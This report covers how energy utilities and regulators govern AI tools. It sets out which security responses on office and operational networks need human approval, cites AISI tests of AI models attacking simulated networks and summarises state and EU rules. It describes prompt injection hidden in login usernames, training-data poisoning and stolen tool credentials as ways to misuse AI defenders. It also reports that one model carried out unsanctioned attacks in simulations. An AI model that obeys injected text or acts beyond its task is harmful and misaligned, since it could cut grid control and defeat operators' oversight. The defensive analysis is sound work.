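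Ofgem prefers to set outcomes and let companies decide how to achieve them. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it means each company chooses which actions need a person's approval. Participants in a later series of discussions favoured a "human-led, AI-assisted" approach, according to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026), although their views are not Ofgem policy. In June 2026 Ofgem also asked companies how they check that their AI works safely and fairly, including in customer service, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026). The answers will help Ofgem decide whether companies need more guidance.

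## Cybersecurity: which responses need a person

Billing staff can take a day to review a disconnection, but a security team may have only minutes to stop an attack. For that reason, software should often respond by itself on office systems. In operational technology (OT), however, a defensive action can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Isolating a server can leave control room operators unable to see what equipment is doing, and a patch or a blocked message can trip equipment.

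### Why OT needs different rules from the office

Suppose an AI tool monitors 5,000 office laptops and 200 OT servers, and each day it wrongly flags 0.1% of each. It would flag five healthy laptops a day, or 1,825 a year. If the tool isolates each one and an employee loses an hour each time, the lost hours add up to about one full-time job, which is a reasonable trade for stopping malware at night. The same error rate would isolate 73 healthy OT servers a year. Control rooms would lose screens, alarms or commands more than once a week, perhaps in a year with no real attacks.

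Many companies now protect office networks with "zero trust", which means trusting no user or device by default and assuming that an attacker is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on April 29 with the FBI and three US government departments, explains how to adapt this approach to OT. CISA calls a blanket application of office methods "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many OT devices are decades old and can't check who sent a command, and an access check that fails at the wrong moment could lock out an operator. The guide is voluntary and covers OT security in general, but it is a sound basis for deciding what an AI defender may do.

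### What AI attackers could do by late 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

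Zero Energy represents a research company, not a utility, despite its name. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't show that AI could evade a capable security team.

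A smaller test, "Cooling Tower", is closer to a utility's situation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the test network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders either.

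Criminals may not have to wait long for similar tools. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It is unclear whether they will also match the closed models' latest gains. The NCSC considers it highly likely that ransomware attacks using AI-powered malware will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

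### Six kinds of response

A security analyst investigates alerts and knows how attackers behave. The operator or gas controller knows what the equipment is doing and who is working on it. The table suggests how to divide decisions between them.

| Response | Network | May be automatic | A security analyst decides | The operator must also consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Office | Monitoring and routine scans | Adding new monitoring software | Not needed |
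| | OT | Reading a copy of network traffic | Changing what triggers an alert | Scanning a device or installing software on it |
| Triage | Office | Grouping alerts and closing known false alarms | Judging serious or unfamiliar alerts | Not needed |
| | OT | Grouping alerts and raising their priority | Closing an alert, after asking the operator about it | Not needed |
| Containment | Office | Isolating a few laptops | Isolating a shared server | Isolating a system the control room uses |
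| | OT | Blocking new remote logins from outside | Disconnecting a laptop that no process is using | Isolating a server or blocking traffic, unless approved in advance |
| Patching | Office | Routine updates | Emergency updates to shared servers | Not needed |
| | OT | Listing the devices that have a flaw | Ranking patches by urgency | Installing a patch |
| Access changes | Office | Locking an account after a suspicious login | Restoring access | Not needed |
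| | OT | Refusing vendor logins outside agreed hours | Removing one person's remote access | Changing control-room logins |
| Recovery | Office | Restoring a laptop from a clean copy | Restoring a shared server | Not needed |
| | OT | Checking that backups are readable | Choosing a backup from before the attack | Loading settings and reconnecting equipment |

**Detection and triage.** Looking for an attacker can itself cause an outage. CISA warns that an ordinary network scan may knock an old device offline. Software that only listens to traffic avoids this risk. It can compare the traffic with a learned baseline of normal behaviour, or with fixed rules about which commands are valid. If the baseline is learned in calm weather, the software may flag traffic during a storm as an attack, so the training period has to cover every way the utility operates.

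Attackers also use the utility's own software, which makes their commands look routine. The quickest way to check a suspicious command, such as one to open a breaker, may be to ask the operator whether they sent it. In 2003, FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted a server without checking with the control room, and a security team could easily repeat that mistake.

CISA advises companies to decide before an attack when and where they would disconnect systems to contain it, and who has the authority to do so. If an attacker has reached the network that runs safety equipment, shutting down the process may be the safest option, but if the attacker has reached only an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, operations can continue. Security staff also need to ask operators which functions can run in isolation, and for how long.

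British and American advice on patching seems to conflict. The NCSC wants organisations to address vulnerabilities within hours, while CISA discourages patching OT outside planned maintenance periods unless the risk is exceptional. A utility can mostly follow both by quickly patching the remote-access systems and firewalls at the edge of the OT network, which CISA says need more frequent updates. It can then shield the older equipment behind them until the next maintenance period, for example with a "virtual patch", a network rule that blocks traffic exploiting the flaw. Such a rule could also block a legitimate command, so the operator should consent to it too. Where a system has a standby server, staff can patch the standby, switch to it and then patch the main server.

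**Access changes.** Attackers often get in with stolen logins. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that misuse of valid accounts was one of four routes that together started 88% of incidents at large organisations. Locking a suspicious office account is therefore sensible, but control-room operators sometimes share one login, and locking it could shut out the whole shift. CISA treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests closely audited "break-glass" accounts to provide it. It also advises against linking the office and OT login systems, because an attacker with office passwords could then use them to reach OT.

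Restoring an OT device means restoring its engineering settings as well as its software. An old backup may contain a relay setting that engineers have since corrected, and a recent one may contain the attacker's changes. CISA recommends testing backups on a separate system or comparing them with the code running on the device. An AI tool could list the differences, but an engineer has to explain each one before the operator reconnects the equipment.

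### A flagged SCADA server during a storm

At 11:40 p.m. during a storm, with 40 lines down and 12 crews at work, an AI tool reports that the main SCADA server is probably compromised. A new administrator account has appeared, and the server is sending data to an unfamiliar computer. Both signs may be harmless. IT staff may have created the account for an extra operator called in to help, and the computer may be part of a backup data link.

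If the tool isolates the server immediately, relays will still disconnect faulted lines, but operators won't see which ones. Switching to the standby server may not help, because an attacker with the main server's passwords may control both. A safer response would be:

1. The tool saves a record of the server's activity, blocks new remote logins from outside and alerts the analyst and the operator together. The utility has approved the block in advance because operators don't need those logins to run the grid.
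2. The analyst asks the operator and the IT staff on duty whether they can explain the account and the data link.
3. If nobody can, the operator agrees to cut the connection between the control network and the office network. SCADA keeps working, although the public outage map stops updating.
4. The operator pauses new switching and sends staff to the most important substations, where they can report readings by phone and operate equipment by hand.
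5. The analyst checks the standby server. If it is clean, the operator agrees to switch to it, and the analyst isolates the main one.

Step 3 works only if the control room can run without the office network, as CISA recommends. The locks and grounding at each work site can't be removed remotely, so they still protect the crews there.

The first three steps might take ten minutes, which is too long if a breaker opens without an operator's command, because the attacker may already control equipment. A written rule should let either the operator or the analyst disconnect the server at once in that case.

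### How attackers can misuse the AI tool itself

An AI security tool gives attackers another target. They could poison its training data by adding misleading examples. If an intruder sends a little unusual traffic every day while the tool is learning, the tool may learn to treat that traffic as normal. Research by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that poisoning may be easier than experts had believed. A utility can reduce the risk by training the tool only on data that staff have checked and by keeping some fixed detection rules.

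Attackers could also steal the tool's login and use it to lock any account or block any connection that the tool can. The tool should therefore have separate, limited logins for the office and OT networks, and its OT login should not be able to change equipment.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, a web page or a support ticket, and the model may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require a stolen password. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, list it among the risks of AI in operational technology (OT).

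### Why a tool that reads outside text should not control equipment

Security tools have to read text written by attackers because it contains evidence of attacks. Suppose an assistant reads login records and can also block traffic to substations. Someone outside the company tries to log in and enters an instruction to block that traffic as the username. The login fails, but the record of the failure includes the username. If the assistant follows the instruction, a person with no access to the network has cut the control room off from its substations.

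Filters can catch some hidden instructions, but attackers can keep rewording them. Human approval helps less than it seems to if the analyst sees only a summary written by the same model, because hidden instructions may have shaped the summary too.

The stronger protection is to separate reading from acting. The assistant that reads outside text should only fill in a short form with fixed choices, such as the server's name and the type of alert. A conventional program can then check the form and take the few automatic actions in the table. An attacker might still trick the assistant into choosing the wrong option, so the form alone must never be enough to isolate an OT server. The analyst should also see the original records.

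Such limits also help when nobody is attacking the tool, because an agent that goes beyond its task is much less dangerous if it cannot reach equipment. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Can a utility still afford to wait for approval?

Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that "human-speed security operations will struggle" against machine-speed attacks. He also warns that in OT the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. A simple calculation can show whether a slow response or a wrong one is the greater danger in a particular case.

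Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real and *q* the chance that a real attacker does serious damage while staff check it. *D* is the cost of that damage, and *B* is the cost of isolating a healthy system. If the check gives the right answer, waiting is cheaper when

*p* × *q* × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose *p* is 10% and *q* is 2%. For a SCADA server, with *D* at $50 million and *B* at $1 million, waiting is expected to cost $100,000 and avoid $900,000 in needless disruption. For a laptop, with *D* at $100,000 and *B* at $100, waiting is expected to cost $200 and save only $90, so the tool should isolate it immediately.

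Faster attackers raise *q*. If it exceeded 18% in this example, isolating the SCADA server at once would be cheaper. AISI's tests suggest that whole attacks still take hours. Help Net Security reports a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run. That leaves time for a ten-minute check if the alarm comes early. There may not be enough time if the attacker is already one command away from operating a breaker when the alarm comes, or if a small utility has no analyst on duty until morning.

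An attacker who learns what triggers automatic isolation can also exploit it by imitating a compromise on several healthy servers. The utility's own defences would then isolate those servers, which could leave control room operators unable to monitor the system. Full automation is therefore a poor response to faster attacks, even when the detector is accurate.

It is better to approve some responses in advance. Once a drill has shown that the control room can work without its link to the office network, operators and analysts can agree that software may cut the link when specified signs appear. They might suspend that rule during storms, when restoration work depends on the link. Software should still need the operator's consent to isolate a SCADA server or block commands to substations, unless there are signs that someone else is already sending commands. CISA recommends testing response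 plans at least once a year, and the utility can use those tests to measure how long approval takes. If it takes 40 minutes to reach an analyst at night, the operator on shift needs the authority and training to act without one.

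## What regulators and laws require

A utility that sets its own limits on AI can ignore them unless someone outside the company checks. In the United States, state regulators have only begun to ask utilities which AI tools they use, and few rules yet specify which actions need a person's approval. The European Union has passed binding requirements for human oversight, but they won't apply to energy utilities until December 2027.

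### Who can check a utility's AI

Federal bodies regulate the high-voltage grid and pipeline safety. NERC's operator standards and PHMSA's control-room rule govern the people an AI tool would advise, but neither limits what the tool may do alone. A state utility commission regulates local service and approves prices, so it can examine billing software and local distribution equipment that NERC's standards don't cover. An attorney general can ask the commission to investigate, but the commission decides whether to do so.

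Good records can reduce the penalty for a violation. According to Mondaq, NERC considers a company's compliance history, whether it self-reported the violation, how well it cooperated and whether it had a compliance programme. A utility that kept its test results and approval logs would have evidence of such a programme.

Courts can also examine an AI tool after it causes damage. According to Mondaq, a power generation company could face a negligence claim for poor testing or oversight, and the tool's vendor could face a product liability claim. If AI controlled a safety-critical system, a court might apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Insurance may not cover the loss, because some policies exclude damage from AI or cyber incidents. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, but only if investigators can trace the damage to the tool.

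Federal AI policy adds little to these powers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order on AI risks. A new order in June 2026 directs federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for infrastructure companies and to give those companies access to AI defence tools. This may help utilities resist attacks, but the order does not require utilities to do anything.

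### New York's order of September 17, 2026

New York's Public Service Commission has ordered the state's gas, water and electric utilities to report on their AI every six months, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). Utilities must file their first reports within 60 days, or by around November 16.

Each utility must file "a complete inventory" of its AI uses and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols, according to Utility Dive (2026). The commission will then judge whether those policies are adequate and robust by comparing them with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. It is concerned about false outputs, bias, privacy, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which usually means a tool fails when conditions change.

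The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this broad definition could include a simple regression that forecasts demand, or even a protective relay. A utility therefore can't leave out a dangerous tool by calling it "analytics" or "automation". But if one company lists every spreadsheet formula and another lists only its language models, the commission can't compare the two inventories. The definition less clearly covers a tool that only drafts emails, although officials told WXXI News that the review will cover generative AI.

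New York utilities have said little publicly about how they control their AI tools. Con Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, find equipment problems early, and strengthen inspections and mapping. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and that it has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. In these statements, neither company mentioned sandbox testing, decision limits or human approval, so the first reports should be much more informative than anything the companies have volunteered.

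The commission has considerable power to act on what it learns. Under section 66 of the state's Public Service Law, published by the New York State Senate, it can, after an investigation and a hearing, order a company to add manufactured gas to its natural gas supply. A utility that knowingly disobeys an order can owe up to $100,000 for each offence, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence. That maximum appears in a 2025 bill on LegiPlex that proposed to replace it with a penalty set by the commission. At the existing rate, deliberately filing a report 30 days late could cost a utility up to $3 million.

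The word "knowingly" would make it hard to punish a utility that leaves a tool out of its inventory because it doesn't know that a vendor has added AI to a product the utility already owns. Yet an unknown tool may be more dangerous than a listed one because nobody has reviewed it. The commission could reduce the problem by requiring utilities to ask every vendor about AI features and file the answers.

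### Could the inventories become paperwork?

A regulator may learn almost nothing about safety from an inventory, even a complete one. The table shows two ways a utility might describe the voltage tool from the testing section.

| Question | An entry that reveals little | An entry a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | "Optimises voltage" | Switches 12 named capacitor banks on two local lines |
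| Is there human oversight? | "Yes" | It acts, then informs the operator, who can stop it |
| How did the utility test it? | "Extensively" | A year in shadow mode, with the number of unsafe recommendations |
| What limits apply? | "Appropriate safeguards" | A separate program enforces voltage limits and a five-minute wait before reconnecting a bank |
| What went wrong? | Nothing filed | Blocked commands, manual corrections and unplanned stops since the last report |
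| What happens if it stops? | "Backup available" | Local controllers return to fixed settings; date and result of the last drill |

Some companies already set terms precise enough for the second kind of entry. Emerald AI, a start-up that manages data centres' power use, told Utility Dive that each utility and data centre agree on limits in advance. The utility sets the maximum size, frequency and length of the cuts it can request, and the minimum notice it must give. The data centre sets a floor to protect its critical work. A regulator could ask for those figures and compare them with a log of actual cuts.

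Even detailed entries only describe how a tool should work. An expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. A commission can test this by picking 30 past decisions at random and asking the utility to show the inputs, the output, any human approval and the result for each. If the utility couldn't reconstruct 10% of its decisions, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. This test would take far less work than auditing every tool, and a utility couldn't pass it by writing a better policy.

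A commission can also find risks that no single utility could. Suppose five utilities each report one demand-forecasting tool, and all five tools run on the same model in the same cloud. Each utility might have a sound fallback for its own tool, but if the model underestimates demand across the region, all five will be short of power on the same evening, and none can count on buying spare power from the others. The commission would notice this shared dependence only if the inventory identified the underlying model and cloud provider as well as the product.

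### What to publish and what to keep secret

Those details could also help attackers. A list of every tool that can change equipment, with its vendor and network connections, would show them what to target. Utilities have a reasonable case for keeping it confidential, but they could also use security as an excuse to hide poor test results.

A commission could divide each report into a public part and a confidential part. The public part would give the tool's purpose, whether it can act alone, who approves its actions and how often it has failed. The confidential part would give model versions, cloud providers and exact limits. The utility would keep network diagrams and login details on its own premises, where inspectors could read them, so that a breach at the commission wouldn't expose the most sensitive details of every utility in the state.

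Under this arrangement, the public still has to rely on the commission to judge the confidential part. Commissions may need to hire or train staff who understand both power systems and AI. Otherwise, an inspector could accept a vendor's explanation without being able to test it.

### Connecticut, Arizona and Montana

On October 13, 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman asked the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) to open a similar review. According to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*, they want utilities to report every AI system, including its objectives, level of human oversight and governing policies. Utilities would also report their data security and cybersecurity protections and breaches, whether or not AI was involved.

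The petition covers storm response, customer systems, forecasting, purchasing, smart meters, outside vendors, and the operation of the grid and power plants. Its question about the "level of human oversight" is the right one, but a utility could answer it by just saying "human in the loop". PURA would learn more if it also asked how much time reviewers have, what evidence they see, and how many planted errors they catch.

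Tong and Coleman's evidence of harm is weak. They claim in their announcement that recent California wildfires were ten times bigger than a utility's AI forecast, but they don't show that a conventional forecast would have been better. They also cite reports that conventional weather models predicted a February storm better than AI models did, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether any utility in the region used the AI models. Their stronger argument is that nobody outside the companies knows enough to judge. Avangrid and Eversource have spoken publicly about adopting AI (Keller, 2026), but they haven't disclosed the full extent of their use in Connecticut. The utilities don't have to report anything in response to the petition unless PURA agrees to require it.

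According to Mondaq, the Arizona Corporation Commission had already asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October 2026. These uses are mostly advisory, so the questions could leave out tools that switch equipment. As of August, no state commission had issued formal guidance on utilities' operational AI. New York requested information in its September order but set no limits.

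Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects the private use of computers from government restrictions, but it also requires a company that lets AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The policy should consider a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The requirement covers the riskiest kind of tool, one that controls equipment. But a company can write a sound policy and never run a drill with the AI switched off, so a policy alone is weak evidence that operators could take over.

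Without such laws, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes on their own. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that accountability and risk management would remain with people. But the company declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it would automate, so outsiders can't judge whether people will have a real chance to intervene.

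### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest general requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, and it excludes AI used only for cybersecurity.

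A tool's classification therefore depends heavily on its purpose. AI that monitors gas pressure and closes a valve when it becomes dangerous would probably be high-risk. A chatbot that answers billing questions would not fall under this heading. The voltage tool is harder to classify because it is meant to save energy, but its mistakes could damage appliances. A vendor might argue that it isn't a safety component. The Act also lets a vendor treat some listed systems as not high-risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task, but the vendor must document its reasons.

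Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the risk, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a safe state.

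These requirements match many of the safeguards for decision limits and fallback, but they don't require a person to approve each action. A system that acts by itself could comply if an operator can monitor and stop it. The Act also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute.

The utility has its own duties as the "deployer". It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A utility that builds its own tool must meet both the provider's and the deployer's duties. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is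 €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU has delayed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including energy supply, now have until December 2, 2027, and AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover has until August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a utility could run an older model for years without meeting Article 14.

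The EU AI Act may also affect American companies. Mondaq advises generators with European operations or customers to check whether their systems are high-risk. A vendor that sells one product in both markets might also give its American customers the same override and stop controls.

### Who pays

A US utility usually recovers the cost of AI from its customers. The prices a commission approves typically cover the company's running costs, the cost of its equipment over time, and a return on the money invested in that equipment. The company earns no return on running costs.

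Suppose a utility buys an AI system for $10 million and recovers the cost from customers over ten years, earning a 9% annual return on the part they haven't yet repaid. Leaving taxes aside, customers would pay about $15 million, including about $5 million in returns. A cloud subscription at $1.2 million a year would cost them $12 million over the same period, but the utility would earn nothing on it. The utility therefore has a financial reason to choose the system that costs customers about $3 million more.

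EE Power's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove* argues that regulators should remove this bias by treating AI according to its function. A utility could then earn a return on the cost of deploying a tool even if it ran in the cloud. Retraining and monitoring would count as recurring costs, like maintenance. This is fairer than basing the treatment on where the software runs, although customers would also pay returns on more kinds of software. The more expensive system in the example may still be the better choice for a tool near the control network, because a utility can more easily freeze the model and operate without the internet when the system runs on its own premises.

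Human oversight is mostly a running cost, so it is an easy place to save money. A utility that cuts two reviewers who cost $120,000 each saves $240,000 a year and can usually keep the money until the commission next resets its prices, while customers bear much of the added risk. The Arizona Corporation Commission has adopted formula rates, which let utilities adjust prices every year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Three of the Arizona Corporation Commission hopefuls push renewable energy*. Annual adjustments could pass such savings to customers sooner, which would weaken the reason to cut reviewers. They could also pass on the cost of a failed AI project sooner, so the commission would have to examine that spending quickly.

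Wilson told Utility Dive that a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can mean a difference of about 100 MW in Santee Cooper's demand, and that a shortage in extreme weather could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Santee Cooper is state-owned, so it has no shareholders to absorb that loss. A commission can refuse to let an investor-owned utility charge customers for costs caused by poor management, as New York did when it made Central Hudson's shareholders pay for the billing settlement. A commission could apply the same principle to AI by letting a utility recover a tool's cost from customers only if it had tested the tool and staffed its review properly.

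### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Legal position in October 2026 | What it could reveal | What it could prevent by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | Binding; first reports due in mid-November | AI tools in use and the policies for them | Little, until the commission acts on the reports |
| Connecticut petition | A request that PURA can accept or refuse | Tools, their purposes and level of human oversight | Nothing unless PURA acts |
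| Arizona inquiry | Open; no AI rules yet | AI use in forecasting, procurement and planning | Nothing directly |
| Montana law | Binding | Whether a company has a risk policy | Little, if nobody tests the policy |
| EU AI Act | Adopted; energy duties begin in December 2027 | Design documents and logs, mainly to authorities | The sale of covered tools that people can't override or stop |
| CISA's and Ofgem's AI guidance | Voluntary | Whatever companies choose to share | Mistakes at companies that follow it |

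Binding design rules offer the most direct protection because they apply before a tool causes harm. But they take years to write, and they cover only tools that fit the legal category. A forecasting tool that isn't classified as a safety component could still leave a region short of power. New York's broad definition would bring that tool to the regulator's attention, but only after the utility had started using it.

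Voluntary guidance can adapt fastest, and CISA's advice on AI in control systems is more specific than anything in New York's order. But the companies most likely to follow voluntary guidance are probably those that were already careful. A commission could fix this by making a few of CISA's recommendations, such as a tested fallback, conditions for using AI on live equipment. It wouldn't need a complete inventory to do so, because any operator responsible for such a tool needs to know how to run the equipment without it.
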